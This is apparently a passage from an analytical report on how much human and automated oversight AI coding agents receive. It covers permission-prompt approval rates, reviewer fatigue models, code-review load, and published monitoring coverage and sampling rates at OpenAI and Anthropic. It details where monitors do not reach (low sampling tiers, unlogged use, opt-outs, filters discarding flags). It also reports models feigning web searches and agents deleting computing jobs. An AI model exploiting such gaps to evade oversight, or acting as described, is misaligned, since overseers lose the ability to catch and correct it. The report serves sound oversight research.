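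*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen level. An expert reviews every decision where the system's confidence score is below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. Each error the random checks uncover raises the threshold, so the expert reviews more. The method works provided the expert is always right and there are enough errors to learn from. In the paper's experiments, which included screening harmful requests to AI models, it needed much less human review than simpler methods.

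Safer systems may also need less checking. The PCAOB lets auditors take smaller samples when they judge that the accounts are less prone to error or that the company's own controls work well. For an AI company, the expected number of harmful acts missed is

N × r × (1 − sd)

where N is the number of actions and r is the share that is harmful. Take the company whose coverage fell from 20% to 5.6% as its agents went from 1 million to 8 million actions a month. If one action in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor's detection rate is 90%, the company would go from missing about 8 harmful acts a month to missing about 76. But if the agents had become about nine times safer over the same year, it would still miss only about 8.

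### What the efficient case depends on

But the company has to know which actions are risky and how safe its agents are, and it learned both largely from earlier oversight. The filter shows how a sorting rule can go wrong. In five of the ten unsafe runs that only the full audit caught, the filter had skipped the crucial action. The skipped actions included a software upgrade and two clicks in a web browser. The experimenters could find these mistakes because they had also run the full audit. A company that has stopped checking the actions it rates low-risk can't make this comparison.

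Random checks of the supposedly safe actions help, but the rule of three limits what they can show. In the example with 80,000 risky actions, the other 7.92 million are supposedly safe. If the company checks 10,000 of them at random and finds nothing, there could still be nearly 2,400 harmful acts among them. The method of Gibbs and colleagues has a similar limit. With random checks at 1%, its main guarantee is uninformative until the system has made more than 100 errors, which is far too many when the harm is severe. For rare errors, they offer a different measure with better guarantees.

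The claim that agents are nine times safer is also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 926,000 is harmful, the company would need about 3.1 million random checks without finding any harm. At 448,000 checks a month, that would take about seven months, and by then the company might well be using a newer model. Finding no harm in a month of thinner monitoring can't show that the cut was safe either. The company still can't rule out up to about 3/(s × d) harmful acts that month, and this limit doubles whenever coverage halves.

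Safety estimates can also be wrong for reasons that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Williams and colleagues forecast how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the test setup and the live product. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of that. A safety estimate can therefore go out of date even if the company keeps the same model.

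Checking everything equally would waste most of a company's reviewers' time. But the company has to use some of the time it saves by checking less to test the assumptions that justified checking less. Under auditing rules, auditors who find more errors in a sample than their risk assessment led them to expect should change the assessment and consider doing more tests.

### A test for a given fall

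To judge a particular fall in the ratio, a company can start by comparing s × d before and after it for the acts the company most needs to catch, such as deleting backups or sending out customer data. The comparison should count only checks that come in time to prevent the harm. If s × d has held steady, and recent random checks of the supposedly low-risk work support the way the company sorts its actions, the fall is probably efficient.

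If the figure has dropped, the company needs evidence that harmful acts have become rare enough to make up for it. That evidence has to cover the current system as people now use it, including any work exempt from monitoring. The company should also use the upper bound on the rate of harm, because if it finds no harm in a sample, its best estimate will be zero however few actions it checked. Without such evidence, it should treat the fall as dangerous. The fall from 20% to 5.6% does not meet this standard. The chance of catching a given harmful act dropped from 18% to 5%, the monitor could not select 44% of actions at all, and nobody had shown that the agents were any safer.

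## How much human attention does each agent action get?

People who supervise coding agents approve nearly every request they see, and many have arranged to see fewer. Most published figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code. Few measure attention directly, and most instead count approvals, interruptions and review comments, which can change for reasons unrelated to how carefully people review the agent's actions.

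### Permission prompts and standing permissions

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic does not explain in either account how it calculated the figure, so part of the rise may reflect a different mix of users.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. The two rates are almost the same, even though only the careful reviewer catches the harmful requests.

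Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't show that they overlook danger in permission prompts, because they may reject a plan simply because they want something different. A plan describes a whole task, whereas a permission prompt may show a single command. Anthropic notes that developers can face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, often in the middle of other work.

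Many actions no longer produce an approval prompt. Users can write an allow-rule, a standing permission for any command that matches a pattern. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, a pace that can't last because it would reach 100% within about a year.

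Some rules are narrow, such as one that lets the agent run a tool for tidying code. Others permit far more than they seem to. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. According to Anthropic, 5% of users have rules that allow every shell command, and another 43% have rules that allow nearly as much. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly half of active users let the agent run almost any command. Otherwise, about a quarter do.

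Other users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person, and leaves out sessions in which nobody is asked to approve anything. As far as the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%, even though allow-rules might have been expected to raise it. If users exempt routine commands, the remaining requests should be riskier on average, and careful reviewers would reject more of them.

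A narrow rule can free the user to focus on less familiar commands, but a broad one hides dangerous commands as well as routine ones.

### What the testers approved

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

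The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, an AI monitor that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

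Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed level as sessions went on.

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points, so the study's setting is a bigger concern than chance. The testers weren't working on their own code, and they may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A developer about to wipe an employer's database might look more carefully. But other conditions should have helped the testers. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes can be subtle. Because some of these conditions could have made the testers perform worse than developers do at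 work and others better, 13.6% is a poor estimate of developers' performance on the job.

The decline over a session is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late, or whether the timing was random. If the timing depended on how people worked, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans, and it promotes the mode partly because business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. The comparison also depends on which commands the experimenters chose. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions.

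Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the result shows that manual approval let serious harm through on real projects, where people had something to lose.

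We can roughly estimate the combined effect with the earlier formula for catching a harmful act, s × d, where s is the share of dangerous commands that produce a prompt and d is the chance that the user rejects a dangerous command when prompted. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and users match the testers' 13.6% rejection rate, users would catch 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%, of dangerous commands. Allow-rules would lower that further.

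Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. That advice makes sense only if those people review the actions much more carefully than the testers did.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* offers a simple model of how fatigue could make additional checks counterproductive. An automated guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests have come before:

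r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring, and r_min is the reviewer's minimum reliability, set at 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers reliability by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it or because the reviewer misses it. The expected number that get through is

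G + Σ (1 − r(ℓ))

where G is the number of dangerous actions that score below the threshold, and the sum covers the dangerous actions that the guard escalates. Lowering the threshold reduces G but gives the reviewer more to read, so the second term tends to rise.

Suppose an agent takes 125 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and C is 25. A good guard might escalate only 25 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones. The reviewer would catch all 8, and the other 2 would get through. If the guard escalated all 125 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the reviewer's average reliability would be about 48%, and about 5 of the 10 dangerous actions would get through.

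The paper's own simulations gave the following results.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises with the number of escalations up to a point, and then falls. Choosing a better escalation threshold improves safety, and so does increasing the reviewer's capacity. For a reviewer who tires after 25 requests, escalating the best share of actions instead of all of them cuts the dangerous actions let through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the reviewer's capacity as well cuts them to 22%.

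In this model, escalating fewer actions to reviewers helps only when the guard is reasonably good at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. If its scores were no better than random, the safest policy would be to escalate everything, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, while dangerous actions that the guard lets run are never caught.

The simulations use a small set of 125 coding-agent actions, which the paper's author deliberately weighted towards hard cases. The author labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Three AI personas stood in for human reviewers, and their agreement score on this set was 0.52. The "pragmatic" persona rated 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one rated only 45 safe. These results show that judgements of risk can depend heavily on the reviewer's tolerance for it, but they don't establish how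 far human reviewers would disagree.

The paper acknowledges that the rise and fall in safety also follows from its assumption that reviewers tire. Nobody has fitted its reliability curve to real people. As a rough check, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell by about 70% between the early prompts and those after the fiftieth, which matches the direction the paper assumes.

In the model, the reviewer catches everything at first, but the testers caught only about 17% of clearly dangerous commands early on. If real users resemble the testers, fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, because even a reviewer who never tired would miss about five in six of these commands. Cutting the number of prompts would then help a great deal only if people read rare prompts differently from frequent ones. That seems plausible, given how often they reject plans, but neither the model nor the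 tester study shows it.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), mentioned earlier, found that experienced Claude Code users approved fewer steps but interrupted more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

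Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The tester study supports part of this argument, because if approvals catch so little, giving them up shouldn't reduce safety much.

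But the interruptions are rare. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the agent's work steps alone. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive sessions and found that each user message set off about ten agent actions on average, with about five for novices at a task and about twelve for experts. At ten actions a turn, interrupting 9% of turns means roughly one interruption for every 110 actions. Even this estimate doesn't cover sessions that run without anyone present, which Anthropic excluded although they make up a substantial share of use.

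Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the interruption rate mainly measures how often people steer the work.

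Unlike a permission prompt, an interruption works only if somebody notices the problem while the agent is still running. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a folder can finish long before anyone reacts.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched their agents work. Most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning while the agent was running. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. These findings cast doubt on Anthropic's inference, from the rising interruption rate, that experienced users are doing some form of active monitoring.

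Both findings could be true. Developers may interrupt more often because they have learned to recognise a stuck agent, without watching more closely. They would then miss an agent that did something harmful quickly and showed no sign of difficulty. But the interviews are limited evidence. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which made watching less necessary.

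These developers put much of their effort into the work before the agent started. They set limits on what it could do, drafted plans with it and broke large jobs into pieces that they could test separately. This fits with users' habit of rejecting plans, and with Anthropic's finding that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Planning can prevent many mistakes, provided the agent follows the plan.

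People also respond to the results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The sessions contain about 229,000 user messages and 2 million agent actions, or roughly nine actions per message, close to Anthropic's figure. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. An AI model classified the pushback, and developers who volunteer their logs may be unusually attentive. Still, people who object to nearly half of an agent's results are paying attention to its work.

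*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* takes a more pessimistic view of the shift. Like Reid and colleagues, it warns that people who only supervise lose the understanding of the work that they need to intervene well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A developer who has stopped approving steps may therefore not know when to stop the agent, even though they can.

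Anthropic (2025) describes a "paradox of supervision", in which checking an agent's code requires skills that people may lose by leaving the coding to the agent. Some of the company's own engineers said in interviews that they worry about this, but the interviews don't show that their ability to check code has declined.

Human involvement per action has clearly fallen within Anthropic. The company reports that between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. From August to December, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, so these declines don't show that people were neglecting oversight.

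Among its outside customers, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex, which included writing a compiler and searching for unknown security flaws. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, so people are least involved in some of the work that is hardest to get right.

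The move from approvals to plans, interruptions and corrections looks like a different kind of oversight, and probably a better one for keeping a project on course. But it provides less protection than careful approval against a single destructive action that takes a second to run. How much protection users have lost depends on how many of them were approving carefully before.

### Reading the code afterwards

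When people don't check an agent's actions as they happen, reviewing the finished code becomes the main human safeguard. The amount of code has grown quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. The company's leaders have also cited 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

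Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. The number of lines still matters for oversight, because reviewers have to read code to find out whether it is necessary.

Other measures show slower growth. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reports a 67% increase in pull requests merged per engineer per day as staff adopted Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had grown 200% over the previous year. The figures cover different periods, so they can't be combined exactly, but they are consistent with pull requests getting larger. If so, a reviewer handling the same number of pull requests as before would have much more to read.

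If engineers review each other's changes, the average amount each has to review grows in proportion to the average amount each merges. An engineer who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would need eight hours a day in 2026 to read everything at the same pace. In practice, reviewers have to read faster, let changes wait, or have a machine do some of the reading.

There are signs of all three. *When AI builds itself* describes human code review as "a new bottleneck". In general, when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall speed. A queue is partly good news for oversight, since it can form only while changes still have to wait for a reviewer, but it also gives everyone a reason to shorten the reviews. Anthropic reports hearing from customers that reviewers skim many pull requests instead of reading them closely. That would be consistent with the fall in human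 comments per line that Bodkin and colleagues measured in open-source AI projects.

At Anthropic, the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced an AI reviewer. The increase came from adding that reviewer, so it doesn't show whether people are reading more closely. A person still has to approve each change, but Anthropic doesn't report how long that person spends on it.

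Reviewing an agent's code can also take more effort per line. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had only a superficial understanding of code they hadn't written. One needed quite some time to work out how to change a font size. An agent asked to fix one fault may also alter other parts of the program, so a careful reviewer has to read everything again. If a change goes through three rounds of review, the reviewer may read three versions of it, although only the last is merged.

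The developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or skimmed its summaries for anything odd. Many accepted code if it passed the tests. Several recognised that this works only if the tests are good. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same misunderstanding into both.

Developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". That code would count as fully reviewed, but someone new to a language can easily miss the less obvious mistakes.

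Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the developers checked the agent's work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent do as it liked on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as nobody later puts a prototype into regular use without reviewing it first.

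Baumann and colleagues used an automated scanner to look for security flaws in code before and after each change. Changes introduced 0.47 apparent flaws per 1,000 lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, 0.15 where people and the agent had shared the work, and 0.12 where people had written all of it. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code and 56% when the work was shared. The researchers note that this could mean the code suited its users better or that they examined it less. The higher rate of flaws makes weaker scrutiny more plausible, although the projects may also have differed in other ways.

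The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to more than half in recent months. Even if agents' code became as secure as people's, the growing volume of code would leave reviewers with more vulnerabilities to find.

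## How much AI activity do monitors read, and how much reaches a person?

People can't read most of what agents do, so AI companies have monitors read it first. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much of their own internal agent use these monitors cover. The share ranges from a small fraction of 1% to close to 100%, depending on the kind of activity. People read far less than the monitors do, and at Anthropic, reviewers look at about 50 agent runs a week.

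### From an agent action to a human reviewer

Several things have to happen before a person sees an action through offline monitoring. The company has to log the action, and its monitoring system needs access to that log. If the monitor reads only a sample, the sample has to include the action. The monitor then has to flag the action, and a second filter must not remove the flag as a likely false alarm. Finally, a reviewer has to open the case.

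Suppose a company's agents take 1 million actions in a week. The flagging and filtering rates below are close to those Anthropic has published, and the other numbers are invented.

| Step | Actions left | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take the action | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| The company logs it | 900,000 | 90% |
| The monitor could read it | 800,000 | 80% |
| The monitor reads it | 200,000 | 20% |
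| The monitor flags it | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| The second filter keeps it | 100 | 0.01% |
| A person reads it | 50 | 0.005% |

The company could truthfully report 90% coverage if it counts the actions it logs, 80% if it counts those its monitor could read, or 20% if it counts those its monitor does read. It could also say that people review flagged cases, although they open only 50 of the 2,000.

The tiny shares at the bottom of the table aren't a problem in themselves, since a monitor is supposed to spare people from reading harmless actions. What matters is how many harmful actions get through each step. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it reads, the filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers open half of the remaining cases at random. The chance that a person sees a given harmful action is then

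0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.072, or about 7%

Now suppose the company stops sampling and its monitor reads all 800,000 actions it can reach, which increases coverage from 20% to 80%. The monitor now raises 8,000 flags, the filter keeps 400 of them, and reviewers have time to open only 50, or one in eight. The chance becomes 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.125, which is still about 7%. Wider monitoring helps human review only if reviewers open more cases or the company can rank the worst cases first. Companies do try to rank cases, so they should gain something from wider coverage, but how much depends on how good the ranking is.

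### OpenAI's coverage of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that its most powerful model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). People see only flagged cases, and OpenAI said the more serious ones go to human review within 30 minutes.

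The denominator leaves out everything customers do with OpenAI's models and any internal agent work that isn't coding. Within coding, the missing 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups. If agents took 10 million actions, 0.1% would still be 10,000.

Two outsiders later made their own estimate of what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining the monitoring system, starting on 21 July. They had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. Making the estimate was one of their main aims.

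*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. METR also looked at agents that used OpenAI's stronger models through the Responses API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model. Only about 75% to 94% of that traffic was eligible, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. So OpenAI could have reported coverage above 99% for its main coding agent while its monitor had no access to as much as a quarter of this wider traffic.

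Coverage of coding agents did not necessarily fall from 99.9% in March to 99.2% in July, because the two figures may cover different categories of traffic. OpenAI counted the coding traffic it monitored, while METR counted the Codex traffic eligible for monitoring. METR's figure is also an upper limit on coverage, because the monitor may not have read all the eligible traffic.

OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among OpenAI's safeguards for developing and using Astra and similar models internally. A trajectory is the complete record of an agent's run. If "universal" means every run of those models inside the company, OpenAI has closed the gap for its most capable systems, though not necessarily for older ones. The METR exercise can't confirm this, because it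 covered the system only up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR did not establish what the expanded system covers.

The expanded system also has more steps at which OpenAI could measure coverage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response. The first is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal calculations for warning signs. The next three are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Probes need much less computing power than a second large model, so a company could scan all its traffic with probes and have a model read only part of it. The company could call either share "monitoring coverage", though the two involve quite different amounts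 of checking.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic publishes several rates. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two offline monitors for internal use of its models. One reads only the model's latest output, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which in an agent session contains the instructions and much of what has happened so far.

Anthropic published a new Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its rates, as summarised in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), match April's. In the table below, an agent scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work in a loop.

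| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions from common agent scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

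In April, the full reading in the first row applied to most, but not all, internal users. The second monitor reads whatever the first one flags as well as its own sample, so flagged traffic gets a closer look than it would from sampling alone.

The 25% rate understates how much of a long session the second monitor reads. If it picks each action independently, the chance that it picks at least one of ten actions is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. When it picks an action, it also reads the earlier part of the session. At the 0.2% rate, the chance for ten actions is 2%. In April Anthropic said that this monitor covered the majority of prompts from the most common scaffolds. By August, according to the blog post, it read roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds at some point. The April figure counts prompts and the August figure counts tokens, so both could describe the same coverage.

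Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, allows a rougher comparison. For more than 90% of employees, a monitor then ran on at least 10% of the code edits and shell commands that Claude Code produced. The nearest match in April is the 25% rate for consequential actions. Coverage of this kind of work probably rose, but the February figure is a minimum and covers one product, while the April figure covers several. If the February rate was exactly 10%, the chance of sampling at least one action from a session of ten actions rose from 65% to 94%. Anthropic also replaced the monitoring model, first with Opus 4.6 and then, for the second monitor, with Opus 4.8. Monitoring at the same sampling rate could therefore catch more in August than in April.

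The other rates in the table can't be compared with February's, because the February report has no matching rates for outputs read in full or for the 5%, 0.2% and 0.02% samples. The 0.2% rate, for example, could be a large improvement on February or no change.

The published rates also leave out much of what Anthropic's models do in training and testing. In April, offline monitoring covered only a minority of agent activity in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and excluded reinforcement learning and most evaluations. Anthropic used separate monitors for reinforcement learning, and it kept records of all reinforcement learning runs and most evaluation runs so investigators could review them later. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally had automated systems review only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

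On 31 August it announced the wider offline monitoring mentioned earlier but did not give sampling rates for the new areas. Traffic counts as covered whether a monitor reads all of it or one exchange in 5,000, so the announcement doesn't show how much the chance of catching a harmful action rose.

For its evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or gaining unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments. Unlike offline monitoring, both classifiers can act before harm occurs.

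### How many cases people read

In February Anthropic's monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. One model removed common kinds of false alarm, and another summarised what remained. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 flags, although a single transcript can contain several flags. By April people were reading about 50 trajectories a week, and this had not changed much by August.

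Anthropic's reviewers read about two and a half times as much in April as in February. It is unclear whether they read a larger share, because the monitors covered more kinds of traffic by then and the reports don't give comparable totals. The number of cases stayed flat between April and August. If agent use doubled in that time, the share that people read would have halved. Anthropic says that by early April its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of monitoring them, but it doesn't say how fast that use has grown since.

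A better monitor can add to the reviewers' backlog. Anthropic's second monitor originally had to give its verdict without reasoning first, and flagged 0.3% of the internal traffic it read. A later version that could reason first flagged 1%. The traffic may also have changed, but at those rates the same volume produces more than three times as many flags. The second filter discards 95% of them, leaving about one in every 2,000 exchanges the monitor read. A summarising tool then selects around 30 transcripts a week from this monitor for a researcher to review.

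Human review depends heavily on that filter because it passes on so few cases, but Anthropic has tested it only lightly. Anthropic added five transcripts of simulated attacks to a day's traffic, and the filtering process surfaced four of them. With such a small sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test on the filter for its other monitor, and it regularly adjusts both filters without measuring how many real problems they then miss. An adjustment could therefore reduce what people see without changing any published coverage figure.

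The filter has already discarded real mistakes. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a person through this process. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the filter concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, such as sabotage. That focus is a defensible use of reviewers' limited attention, and the process did surface several of the most serious things the model did. But it also means that few cases may reach reviewers even when many things have gone wrong.

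*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that outsiders can't judge Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring system from what each company has published. It criticises Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag simulated attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review. The five-transcript test is a partial answer at best. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every case that employees noticed independently, which GovAI considers weak evidence because employees may notice only the obvious ones.

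Reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag. This happened at Anthropic with the environments, or practice tasks, that it uses in reinforcement learning. By spring 2026 it was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each one that the automated checks flagged, and faults were arriving faster than staff could fix them. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, and its checks flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. It later found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. These reviewers were checking training tasks rather than agents' actions, but this is the clearest published case of a developer slowing an activity because its checks had fallen behind.

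### What other developers have published

As far as GovAI knew, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about their offline monitoring. If that is right, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have published no coverage figures and no counts of the cases their staff read. Google DeepMind's roadmap for monitoring its internal agents contains plans rather than measured coverage.

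These companies may still monitor their agents, perhaps extensively. But outsiders can't calculate an oversight ratio for a company that publishes neither its monitoring nor its volume of agent activity, so Anthropic shouldn't be ranked below them for disclosing that it reads 0.02% of some traffic.

### Why coverage differs between kinds of traffic

Cost probably explains part of the pattern in Anthropic's rates. Suppose an agent session has 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens. A monitor that reads only the new output at each step reads 100,000 tokens in total. A monitor that rereads the whole session at every step reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens, about 50 times as many. Developers can reduce the repeated processing by storing earlier results, but a company would still have good reason to run the narrow monitor on everything and the thorough one on a sample.

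Privacy rules out some monitoring that a company could afford. In February, a fairly small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of monitoring, for example because they used Claude Code with customers' data and the monitor could not yet protect it adequately. Anthropic also said then that it did not monitor the use of Claude Gov, its models for US national security work, which run on classified networks. For outside customers, monitoring also depends on how long a company keeps records. The blog post on the August report describes Anthropic's plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing would lose some privacy so that it could detect more.

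Offline monitors also depend on logging. The August report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log and whose agents deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic still did not have offline monitoring for all employees or for all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

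Expected danger probably also affects the sampling rate, which would explain why consequential actions are sampled at 25% and other traffic at 0.2%. Sandboxed tests seemed to need less monitoring because the sandbox was supposed to contain any harm. But these judgements about danger can be wrong. According to the blog post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened on traffic it sampled at 0.2%. In the earlier example, which used the same rate, the first catch came on average at around the 556th harmful act.

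## How much evaluation does each new model get?

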